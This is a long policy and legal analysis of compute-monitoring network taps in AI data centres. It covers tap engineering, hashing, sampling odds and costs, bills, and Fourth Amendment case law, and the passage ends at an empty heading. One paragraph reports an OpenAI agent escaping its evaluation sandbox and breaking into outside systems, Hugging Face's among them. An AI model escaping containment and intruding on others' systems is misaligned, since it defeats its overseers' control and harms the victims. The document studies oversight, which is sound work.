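# Network Taps on AI Data Centres and the Fourth Amendment: Could Compute Monitoring Survive a Court Challenge?

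## Compute monitoring and the Fourth Amendment in outline

Compute monitoring is a way of governing artificial intelligence in which a government tracks who is using very large amounts of compute, and for what. Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Developers train the most capable models, known as frontier models, in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Some proposals would monitor those data centres with network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a network link without interrupting it. A US law requiring such monitoring would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. No American law yet requires a tap for AI oversight, so no court has ruled on one, and lawyers have to reason from cases about hotels, junkyards, telephone records and email.

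### Why large training runs are hard to hide

The case for monitoring compute rather than data or algorithms rests mostly on its physical nature. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, gives three reasons: officials can measure compute, a small number of companies supply most of it, and nobody can train a large model without the infrastructure that delivers it. Although an algorithm fits on a portable drive, a frontier training run needs a building, a power supply and usually months of machine time.

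Some arithmetic gives a sense of the scale. The total number of operations in a training run is

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the operations each chip can perform per second, *u* the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice, and *t* the time in seconds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July of that year, sets its threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 operations. Suppose each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the run achieves 40 per cent of that, and the developer wants to finish in 100 days. Then *N* comes to about 29,000 chips. Chips of that speed, such as Nvidia's H100, draw something like 1.4 kilowatts each with their servers and cooling, so the run needs about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Newer chips do the same work on less electricity, and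 a developer can spread a run over several sites or a longer period. The figure is a rough guide to what an official could notice from outside, and a determined developer could stay under it.

The amount of compute a customer used also reveals little about its purpose. As Lu points out, a government that knows only the amount cannot tell a model with dangerous capabilities from a harmless one of similar size. This limitation causes most of the legal trouble, because the obvious remedy is to look more closely at how the compute is used.

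### From usage reports to full capture

Proposals for looking more closely differ in how much of the data centre, and of the data inside it, they open to the government. From least to most intrusive, the main methods are these:

1. Reports of compute use. A company notifies a government office that a training run above some threshold is under way, how much compute it takes and how long it lasts. Nobody from outside enters the building or handles the data.
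2. Customer identification. The company that runs the data centre also reports who rented the machines and how they paid. It holds most of this already, for billing.
3. On-site inspection. Officials, or auditors acting under a legal mandate, visit the data centre, count chips, read logs and question staff. They see a good deal, but they leave.
4. Traffic sampling. A device stays on the network and copies a fraction of what passes, or only the addressing information on each message, or only short fingerprints of the data that someone could check later.
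5. Full traffic capture. The device copies everything on the link, content included. Depending on where it sits and on what the customer has encrypted, that could mean training data, a model's internal parameters, or the questions that members of the public type into a chatbot.

The order is not strict. An inspector who copies a disk collects more information than a device that samples addresses. A reporting duty can also become intrusive if the company has to examine its customers' work to comply. Lu argues that requiring companies to report objective figures, such as processing power or training time, is probably constitutional, but that demanding the data itself, or a judgement about what a model might do, implicates protected rights. That analysis concerns cloud companies handing over information about their customers. A government device on the cable would collect information directly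 rather than through the company, which makes some of the questions simpler and others much harder.

### US policy in December 2026

Export rules restrict where advanced chips may go, but no federal statute, regulation or order requires a tap on a data-centre network for AI oversight. The United States has instead a draft rule, an arrangement for testing models before release, and a growing number of bills.

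The draft rule came closest to compute monitoring in the full sense. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that American cloud companies report any training run by a foreign person for a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity. Each report would also have identified the customer, giving their name and address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one from the first Trump administration and the other President Biden's AI order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but the earlier order remained in place. Lu, writing in autumn 2025, still treated the rule as a draft, which has no binding force.

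The draft's wording is still worth studying. Lu makes two observations about it that seem to conflict. First, the draft went further than a plain compute threshold because it depended on a model's capabilities. It did not explain who would determine those capabilities or how, so compliance could extend to training data and other model inputs. Second, it required companies to report only what they knew, with no duty to search. Both can be true, but then the rule would have missed every customer whose purpose the company did not know, and a company that sells encrypted computing learns very little. To close that gap, a rule would have to order someone to look for the missing information.

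The second Trump administration began by assessing the models themselves. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of commercial models. As SecureWorld reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), the order invited but did not require developers to submit their most powerful systems up to 30 days before wider release.

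Events in July made the voluntary approach look weaker. During a test, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, a sealed environment for evaluation, and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to Tech Policy Press's *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July. The episode is some argument for keeping a record of what leaves a data centre, which could help trace a break-in to its source. The main bills introduced that month took a different approach.

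On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, published a package of bills under the heading *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). One of them, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), would require the provider of a frontier model to give the NSA access to it at least 21 days before release, including the weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) and the software needed to run it. A provider that failed to do so would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no compute threshold. Its access provision covers the finished model and gives the NSA no power to enter the data centre where the developer trained it. The NSA also could not delay a release. The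 law firm King & Spalding called the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

The Secure AI Development Act would let a provider contest whether its model belongs on a new public registry. If the demand is for the model's weights, however, the bill offers only seven days' notice before enforcement, during which the provider must withdraw the model and hand over access. The notice gives the provider time to comply but no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, a distinction that matters a great deal in Fourth Amendment law on inspections.

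Warner's other U.S. Senate bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S. 5054), would require the operator of any data centre with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report each year on the site's monthly electricity and water use, peak demand and backup power. The government would publish the reports. The bill gives officials no power to inspect. To check a figure, they could request information from the electric or water utility, but the bill provides for no such request to the operator. The bill comes closest to addressing how the computers are used in its tax provisions, which would deny a valuable deduction to many facilities that devote at least 20 per cent of their space or capacity to AI. It is unclear whether space or capacity is the measure because, as King & Spalding note, the bill does not define how to calculate the share.

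The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), would require a form of private inspection. Under its July text, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed private verifier and give it access to records, staff and systems. The Commerce Department could demand the verifier's full report and supporting materials. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violation. The text provides for no taps and no government inspection of data centres. This leaves a gap, because an official who orders a training run to stop will want a way to check that it has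 stopped.

None of this had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The bills have nevertheless grown stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious contenders as of 4 December: a revised *FRONTIER Act*, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would even require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues regard as putting the administration's current practice into law. They also report that a White House task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The new regulator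 could evaluate and block models without monitoring network cables, but it would be the natural agency to monitor them if Congress ever asked.

States could act too. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed testing and other duties on developers above a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. None of the three federal bills would displace stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Fourth Amendment also binds state governments, so a tap required by state law would face the same challenge.

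### Government, operator, tenant, user

A tap affects four parties, and their interests do not line up.

The government wants to know whether a training run is taking place, how large it is, and perhaps what kind of model it will produce. The Fourth Amendment gives an agency checking compliance with a licensing rule more leeway to collect this information than it gives a prosecutor seeking evidence of a crime.

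The operator is the company that runs the data centre. It owns or leases the building and the cables, and it would have to host the device. It also sells confidentiality. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud operators, all offer encryption and "confidential computing", which processes data inside isolated hardware so that even the operator cannot read it. Lu reports that Microsoft says it builds no back doors into its products and gives no government its encryption keys, and that Amazon discloses customers' content only when the law or a binding order requires it. Amazon's customers therefore have notice that a lawful demand will succeed, but whether a demand for a tap is lawful is in dispute.

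The tenant is the customer that rents the machines, such as an AI developer. Its training data and model weights may be the most valuable things it owns. An operator might accept a tap to stay on good terms with a regulator, or because a competitor has one, while its tenant would fight it in court. This conflict doesn't arise when the operator and tenant are the same company, as when Google trains its own models in its own data centres.

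The last group is the tenant's users, the people and businesses that send questions, documents and code to a model. They have no contract with the operator and probably do not know which data centre handles their messages. A tap might never collect their data if the machines are used only for training, but it could collect a great deal if the machines also answer the public's queries. Many of those users will be suspected of nothing and will never learn that their data was collected.

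### The Amendment and the order of questions

The Fourth Amendment has two clauses. The first protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. The second allows a warrant only on "probable cause", backed by a sworn statement, and requires the warrant to specify where officials will search and whom or what they will seize.

The Fourth Amendment requires searches to be reasonable and warrants to meet certain standards, but it does not specify how these two clauses fit together or require a warrant for every search. The Supreme Court has filled this gap by presuming that a search without a warrant is unreasonable unless it falls within a recognised exception. A compute-monitoring law that dispenses with warrants therefore starts at a disadvantage that the government has to overcome.

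A court would normally work through four questions.

A Fourth Amendment challenge must first show government action, because the Amendment restrains only the government and its agents. An operator that inspects its own network for its own reasons can do things that an official could not. If a statute orders the operator to look, or if it looks mainly to help the authorities, a court may treat it as an agent of the government. A tap that an agency installs and reads itself is plainly government action.

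A court would have to decide whether the monitoring is a search. The government conducts a search when it physically intrudes on someone's property to obtain information, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The second test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). The answer can differ between methods of monitoring and between the four parties. For example, copying the addressing information on a message may not be a search, even where copying its content would be. If nothing in the scheme is a search of anyone, the Fourth Amendment does not restrict it.

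A conventional warrant needs probable cause and a particular description of what will be searched and seized, which suits an investigation into one suspicious training run. It fits badly with routine monitoring of every large data centre, which is meant to cover sites where nobody yet suspects anything.

If there is no warrant, the question is whether an exception applies. Consent is one exception, and national security may be another, within limits the courts have never fully settled. The most important for a regulatory scheme is the exception for administrative searches, which are inspections meant to enforce regulations rather than to gather evidence of ordinary crime.

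In an ordinary administrative search, the government does not need to suspect the business it inspects, but the business must have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker without first being penalised for refusing. This is called precompliance review. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotelkeeper who refused could be arrested on the spot without such review. The exception is for closely regulated industries. A business that enters one accepts so much government oversight that the state may inspect it with neither a warrant nor precompliance review, provided the inspection scheme meets three conditions from *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an automobile junkyard.

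A government defending a warrantless tap would want data centres treated as a closely regulated industry, and the operators will argue that renting out computers is nothing like dismantling cars. If the operators win, the tap could still be lawful under the ordinary rule for administrative searches, but the government would have to give the operator a hearing before installing it. It is less clear whether the tenant and its users are also entitled to a hearing, because the inspection cases mostly concern a business objecting to a search of its own premises or records, and most of the data crossing a cable in a rented data centre belongs to someone else.

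## What a network tap in an AI data centre collects

How a court treats a tap will depend on what the device copies and who can read the copy afterwards. Engineers published the most detailed designs in 2026, mostly for a possible treaty between the United States and China, so they assumed that the two governments would distrust each other's equipment. An American agency monitoring an American company could use a much simpler device. The treaty designs still matter for a domestic law because they include extensive protections to keep the monitoring government from learning the operator's secrets. A company challenging a cruder tap could cite these designs as evidence that the government did not need to collect so much.

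### From light in a fibre to a signed record

Most of the longer links in a data centre are glass fibres that carry data as pulses of light. Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), explains how to copy that light with a splitter. The simplest splitter is two fibres with their glass cores fused together. Most of the light continues to its destination, and a small share crosses into the second fibre, which leads to the monitoring equipment.

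A passive tap of this kind puts no electronics on the live link. It adds no delay and cannot alter or block the traffic, but it does dim the signal. The loss in decibels is

$$L = -10 \log_{10}(s)$$

where *s* is the share of the light that stays on the live link. A 90/10 split costs 0.46 decibels and a 95/5 split 0.22, plus a little for the joins. Fast links have little light to spare, however. Drawing on Meta's measurements of its own equipment, Cankaya expects half a decibel to raise the failure rate measurably across a large fleet, and even a brief fault can interrupt a training job.

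An active tap sits in the path of the traffic. It receives the signal, converts it to electronic form and sends it on again, so it can delay traffic, rewrite headers or, with the right keys, decrypt. If it breaks and there is no spare, the link goes down. Cankaya favours active taps at the perimeter, where a few extra milliseconds hardly matter, and passive ones inside the building, where they do. Copper cables, which join chips within a rack, are harder to tap because glass splitters don't work on them, so tapping them requires active electronics and the manufacturer's help. The choice of tap could matter in court, because an operator can fairly complain that an active tap puts a government machine in control of its connection. That complaint is harder to make about a passive glass splitter.

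Data crosses a network in packets, each with a payload wrapped in several layers of addressing called headers. Once the tap has its copy, a small processor reads the headers, mainly to find where the payload begins. When a chatbot streams an answer, each word or part of a word travels in its own bundle of text, which in OpenAI's format includes a request number, a time and the name of the model. The whole bundle is payload, and in Cankaya's example it takes 228 characters to deliver the word "Hello". A tap that kept only headers would show which machines exchanged data, how much and when, but not which model gave the answer.

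The processor then hashes the payload. A hash function such as SHA-3 turns an input of any length into a short string, 256 bits in one common version, so a one-line prompt and a terabyte of model weights can produce hashes of the same size. Changing a single character of the input gives a completely different hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash alone. A hash can still confirm a guess about the data, because anyone who has the same bytes, split at the same points, can hash them and check for a match.

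Engineers also have to decide what to hash. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by Amodo, a British hardware firm developing such devices, lists several options, including the entire packet, the payload alone, or a payload reassembled from several packets. Operators do not normally keep headers for long, and a hash cannot be reproduced if even one digit of its input is missing. Cankaya therefore proposes either hashing only payloads or storing the headers as well. Storing the headers would roughly triple the storage the government needs.

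Finally, the tap signs the record with a key locked inside the device, so that anyone can later check which tap produced it and whether somebody has altered it. In the research note, the tap also adds a timestamp. By June, Cankaya had dropped that step. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the operator and the government each log the time a hash arrives.

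### Producing the data behind a hash

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies these steps to everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The paper's device sits on every link between the cluster and the outside world, just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. It standardises the packets' headers and timing, hashes the payloads and sends only the hashes to the government. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the operator a copy of whatever the government receives. Since the operator has the original data, it can recompute each hash and confirm that the device is sending nothing else.

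At this stage the government holds a long list of numbers it cannot read, and the operator holds the plaintext. The list becomes useful when the government challenges part of it. Cankaya's working paper traces a single chatbot request through the process:

1. The request and its answer cross the tap mixed in with everything else on the link, including administrators' sessions, file transfers and other tenants' traffic. The tap hashes the stream in groups of packets.
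2. The operator stores the plaintext and writes a manifest, which is its own account of what each stretch of hashes corresponds to.
3. At any later date, the government picks hashes at random and sends its selection to a sealed set of computers inside the operator's building.
4. The operator supplies the matching plaintext, and the computers hash it again. If data is missing or a hash does not match, the operator has failed the challenge.
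5. The computers reassemble the request, run the declared model on it and compare the result with the recorded answer. They then check the work against the rules, for example whether the model was an approved one.
6. Separate machines trusted by the government, the operator and a third party must agree before any result leaves the room. If they find no problem, the result can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

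Rerunning a model is harder than rehashing a file, because harmless rounding differences often lead to slightly different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by comparing the words a model generated with the predictions of a trusted reference copy, which helps to tell ordinary noise from an error or tampering.

Under this scheme, no official needs to read anyone's messages, but government-approved software examines the sampled ones in full. Whether hashing the rest avoids a search remains a legal question. The scheme also depends on the operator keeping data that it might otherwise delete. Cankaya notes that most privacy-focused AI services protect their customers by logging nothing and erasing data immediately. A duty to retain plaintext would end that practice for every user on the link, including the great majority whose messages are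 never sampled.

### What each tap point reveals

Perimeter links carry the prompts that users type, the answers they get back, and the commands and training scripts that administrators send in. Between them these show what work somebody requested and what came out. The volume is modest. Cankaya's example is a unit of 256 Nvidia chips serving a large language model at full capacity, which produces about 385,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At 250 bytes each, with their wrapping, that comes to

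$$385{,}000 \times 250 \approx 96 \text{ million bytes per second}$$

or about 0.77 gigabits a second, which an inexpensive network card could handle.

A tap on the storage links records which datasets a training run reads, which model weights the chips load, and when the developer saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of a partly trained model. Few members of the public are directly connected to this traffic, although their writing or photographs may be in the datasets. For the tenant, this is probably the most sensitive tap point, because a full copy of the traffic would contain the finished model.

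The links between chips carry gradients, which are the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters, and activations, which are the intermediate results of running data through the model. Both look like long lists of numbers to a human reader, but if they are labelled with the job and the part of the model they came from, they can identify a particular computation almost uniquely. The same 256-chip unit can exchange more than 200 terabits a second with its neighbours, which is over 250,000 times its perimeter traffic and too much for anyone to store. Cankaya proposes fitting a splitter to every fibre and having a selector open one at a time at random, so that the equipment processes about 0.01 per cent of the traffic. Because the operator cannot store the whole stream or reliably regenerate it bit for bit, the tap may have to keep the sampled fragments itself. In that case a government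 device holds actual content, which the perimeter design avoids.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a related arrangement in which taps at each server, or higher up the network, log random samples of the data entering and leaving the AI chips. The paper describes tapping the connections of individual chips as very difficult.

A legislature therefore faces an awkward choice. The perimeter tap is the cheapest and most informative, but at a site that also answers queries, it collects the most data from the public. Internal taps expose less of the public's data but cost much more.

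A government that only wants to know whether a cluster is training a model may not need the content of its traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured only the amount of traffic between two servers with two AI chips each. Training averaged about a gigabyte a second, roughly 100,000 times the ten kilobytes a second for answering text queries. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, closer to their alarm threshold of one megabyte a second, and loading a model briefly exceeded it. The test was very small, and the software ran on the operator's own machines, so the readings are only as reliable as the operator. The method also cannot distinguish one model from another, and it may misjudge reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model spends much of its time generating answers. Still, an operator's lawyers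 could cite it as an example of a less intrusive way to find out whether a cluster is training a model.

### Where the operator decrypts

Users' messages normally cross the internet encrypted, so what a tap can read depends on where the operator decrypts them. The two designs published in April describe the usual arrangement differently. According to Cankaya's research note, providers typically decrypt traffic at the edge of their own network, so it often enters the data centre in readable form. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, traffic arrives encrypted and is decrypted at a gateway inside the building. Practice probably varies between companies. A tap on the outer side of such a gateway copies encrypted contents with readable addresses, while a tap on the inner side copies everything in readable form. A statute that required a tap "at the perimeter" without further detail would leave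 it unclear whether Congress had authorised the copying of readable messages.

The operator usually holds the keys for each session and can store them until a challenge comes, so encryption inside the building does not always prevent a later check. Confidential computing keeps the keys from the operator too, and perhaps nobody can recover them after the session ends. The government could ban confidential computing on the monitored links, but tenants would lose the protection it gives them. It could also try to place an active tap in the middle of the encrypted connection, which Cankaya regards as possible but more complex. Otherwise it could collect only addresses and traffic volumes. The problem was still limited in April 2026, when Cankaya reported that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal links and that Google, Amazon and AMD chips did not encrypt chip-to-chip connections.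 Nvidia was moving towards encrypting its own.

### The cost for a $10 billion site

For a data centre with 200,000 chips, Cankaya estimates perimeter traffic of about 600 gigabits a second and then allows for 100 times as much. Even that would need only about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450:

$$150 \times \$5{,}000 + 300 \times \$450 = \$885{,}000$$

Cankaya compares the cost of the taps with that of Colossus 1, a data centre that the AI company xAI built for about $9.3 billion. The taps come to just under 0.01 per cent of that, and at that rate, taps for a $10 billion site would cost less than $1 million.

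Internal taps on the links between chips would cost an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the cost of the data centre, or $20 million to $150 million on the same site. The low end covers splitters between large groups of chips, and the price rises as the taps go deeper or the operator has to replace optical parts. Storage taps would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent, or $30 million to $50 million. An appendix instead gives 0.6 to 0.75 per cent for storage taps, which roughly matches the total for the listed parts when replacement transceivers are included.

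These prices mainly cover hardware and leave out the guards, the sealed computers for challenges and the operator's storage. On Cankaya's traffic figures, the same 200,000-chip site would send about 6.5 petabytes across its perimeter each day at full load, although much of that is repetitive wrapping that should compress well. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storage would cost a negligible fraction of the price of a modern data centre. If they are right, an operator would struggle to call a perimeter tap an expensive burden. It would have a real argument against internal taps, which could cost up to $150 million.

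### How many intervals to check

The government does not have to open everything the tap has recorded. Suppose it divides the record into intervals, a fraction *f* of which contain work that the operator did not declare, and checks *n* of them at random. The chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1 per cent of the intervals contain undeclared work, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of them. The total number of intervals hardly affects this chance. With one-minute intervals, 300 checks cover five hours of traffic, less than 0.06 per cent of a year. If only 0.1 per cent of the intervals contained undeclared work, the government would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. A long training run is far easier to find. If undeclared training appeared in the record on 100 days of the year, checking ten days at random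 would give about a 96 per cent chance of finding it.

The calculation assumes that the tap has recorded every interval, that the operator cannot predict which intervals will be checked, and that a check always detects undeclared work if it is present. If checks detect such work only half the time, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose one honest interval in a thousand fails its check because of a technical fault. Over 300 checks, an honest operator would then have a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure. Cankaya's working paper acknowledges that a mismatch does not show whether the cause was cheating or a flipped bit, and calls for testing and an agreed procedure for investigating. A domestic law would need such a procedure even more if a failed check could lead to a fine. Sampling limits what the government examines, but the tap still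 copies all the traffic. How much weight a court would give to the government opening so little of it is a question of reasonableness.

### Working parts and an unfinished system

Network taps are ordinary equipment. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its trading traffic, and roughly 100 communications providers in the United States have a passive probe for lawful interception, according to Cankaya's working paper. American networks already host equipment for government surveillance. However, a wiretap ordinarily follows a court order against a particular target, whereas an AI tap would run all the time.

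Engineers have tested much less of the AI version. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their gateway in software at about 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than one typical perimeter link. They point to faster systems that do similar jobs, but say the design still needs empirical validation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026 have prototyped physical taps. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot that combines taps with re-running the computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

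The field is also tiny. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo and admits to "talking our own book", estimated in August that about 15 engineers worldwide worked on it full time and that total spending so far was under £15 million (*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, 2026). Amodo's own progress review graded 13 of 17 strands of engineering work as not started or not on track, according to *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates a hashing tap. Few people have tried to break these systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project to do so, whose targets include detection of traffic above approved thresholds.

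Some of the open questions are about physics, such as whether passive splitters leave enough light on the fastest links, but others would matter more to a judge. Nobody has established what mix of traffic crosses the edge of an AI data centre, or how much of it an operator could account for by re-running declared work. Ordinary cloud customers make that accounting harder because their databases and websites are not AI jobs, and Baker and colleagues treat such workloads as a separate problem. The perimeter design also works only if the tapped cables are the only way in or out, and ensuring this requires cameras, inspections and perhaps guards, which are themselves an intrusion. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) thought that governments could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, so a law passed now would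 probably have to begin with something cruder than the best designs on paper.

### Six designs compared

The header-only tap and full capture in the table are plain variants that a legislature could write. The others follow published designs.

| Design | What the device copies | Who holds it | What the government sees | Whose data it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume meter (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | Counts of bytes and packets | The operator, which shares the readings | How much traffic passed, and when | Operator and tenant, as a pattern of use |
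| Header-only tap | Addresses, sizes and times | The government | Which machines communicated, when and how much | Operator and tenant; users if their addresses reach the tap |
| Perimeter hashing (Cankaya and colleagues) | All payloads, reduced at once to hashes | The government has the hashes, the operator the plaintext | Hashes, then a verdict on sampled intervals | Tenant and users; the operator keeps everything and software examines samples |
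| Storage-link hashing (Cankaya) | Datasets and model weights, reduced to hashes | The government has the hashes, the operator the files | Hashes, then a verdict on challenged files | Tenant; people whose data is in the datasets |
| Sampled internal tap (Cankaya) | Random fragments of gradients and activations | Possibly the tap itself | A verdict after a partial re-run | Mainly the tenant; users if the chips answer queries |
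| Full content capture | Everything on the link | The government | Everything it can decrypt | Operator, tenant and users |

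## Deciding whether a tap is a search, and whose rights it touches

A tap is a search if it physically intrudes on someone's property or invades their privacy. The property test mostly helps the operator, who owns the cables, while a user who owns nothing in the building has to rely on the privacy test. A tap can therefore be a search of one party and not of another.

### Attaching a device to private equipment

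In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers fixed a GPS tracker to the underside of a Jeep and followed it for 28 days. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the government had physically occupied private property to obtain information. This was so even though the tracker did no damage and recorded journeys that anybody could have watched from the pavement. The government conducts a search only if it gathers information through a trespass or an invasion of privacy.

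A network tap meets both conditions. To install even a passive splitter, a technician has to open the operator's fibre link and insert government hardware that diverts some of the light so that it can be read. The agency's regulatory purpose makes no difference at this stage. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the Court applied *Jones* to a tracking device that a sex offender had to wear under a civil monitoring programme. An agency that installs a tap over the operator's objection therefore probably searches the operator's property, even if the device only counts bytes. Lower courts disagree about how *Jones* applies in heavily regulated industries, but outside those industries the operator has a strong argument that the tap is a search.

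Congress could try to avoid *Jones* by ordering operators to buy, own and run the taps themselves and send in the readings, so that the government attaches nothing to the cable. The Fourth Amendment would still apply if a court treated the operator as the government's agent, which is likely when a statute gives the operator no choice. But the dispute would then be about privacy and records rather than a physical device on the cable.

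The tenant's position under *Jones* depends on its contract. The Jeep was registered to Jones's wife, but Jones was its only regular driver, and the Court thought that gave him enough of a property interest. A tenant that rents servers by the hour has no comparable interest in the operator's network cables. Two cases from the 1980s weaken its position further. In both, agents hid a radio beeper in a container of chemicals with the owner's permission before the suspect collected it, and the *Jones* majority saw no trespass against the suspect. A tap that the operator agreed to host before the tenant arrived looks much the same. But some AI developers own their servers and lease only the floor space and power. If a tap goes on their cables, they can make the same argument as Jones.

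### Privacy inside an industrial building

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents used a device on the outside of a public telephone booth to record a man placing bets. The Court held that this was a search even though the device never entered the booth. Later courts adopted the test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society accept that expectation as reasonable.

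An operator can easily show that it expects privacy by pointing to its fences, guards and locked cages. Showing that the expectation is reasonable is harder, because courts protect business premises less than homes. The leading example is *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986). After Dow refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan a second time, the agency hired a commercial photographer to fly over it with a mapping camera. Enlargements could show wires half an inch thick. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the photography was not a search, because it considered the plant's open areas more like a field than the surroundings of a house.

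Under *Dow*, an AI regulator could probably photograph a data centre from the air, count the cooling units and estimate the site's power draw without conducting a search. The case gives much less support to a tap, because the majority warned that an electronic device able to penetrate walls and record talk of chemical formulae or trade secrets would raise far more serious questions. A tap on a storage link, which can record a company's model weights, is much closer to that device than to a camera in an aeroplane.

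Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment, like the mapping camera in *Dow*, and the government might rely on that comparison. But the camera recorded what was visible from public airspace, whereas no member of the public may lawfully open an operator's cable. Corporations do have weaker privacy rights than individuals, as the Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), but this will probably matter more to whether a search was reasonable than to whether one occurred.

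### Customers who hand their data to a company

The third-party doctrine is an obstacle for tenants and users but not for the operator. Under it, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) is the closest of the older cases to a network tap. Police investigating a robbery asked the telephone company, without a warrant, to install a pen register, a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court held that this was not a search because the suspect had conveyed the numbers to the company to make his calls. He also could not claim an invasion of his property, because the device was in the company's offices.

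A header-only tap is a modern pen register, recording who contacted whom and when but not the message. Federal appeals courts have extended *Smith* to internet addresses, and Lu cites several rulings that an IP address carries no substance of its own. The Federal Public Defender, District of Nevada, challenged this extension in a *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), arguing on behalf of a convicted man named James Burns that 23 days of IP addresses from a TikTok account had let police follow its user from place to place. The petition is an advocate's brief, and Burns lost in the Ninth Circuit. However, the Supreme Court's docket for *James Patrick Burns, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) shows that on 11 August the Court asked the government to respond after it had waived its right to do so.

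The objection in *Burns* depends on addresses that can be traced to a person. The addresses that machines inside a data centre use for each other reveal nothing about where anybody has been. A legislature could therefore strengthen the legal case for a header-only tap by requiring it to be placed after the point where the operator's equipment removes users' addresses.

Message content has stronger protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators looking into a seller of herbal supplements had his internet provider keep copies of his future email without telling him, and later obtained about 27,000 messages without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment. It distinguished *United States v. Miller* (1976), in which the Supreme Court had allowed the government to obtain a customer's cheques and deposit slips from a bank, because the bank was the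 intended recipient of those papers and used them in its business, while the email provider only carried messages addressed to other people.

That distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. The company running the data centre carries a user's question much as an email provider carries a message, but the AI developer is in a sense the recipient, because its model processes the question and generates the answer. A prosecutor relying on *Miller* would argue that the user chose to share the question with the developer, though the Supreme Court's more recent cases make that argument much harder to win.

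In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five votes to four that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of cell-site records, which phone companies keep of the masts each phone connects to. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal far more about a person's life than dialled numbers do, and because people do not share them in any ordinary sense, since a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. The majority left *Smith* and *Miller* in place.

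### What the Court held in *Chatrie*

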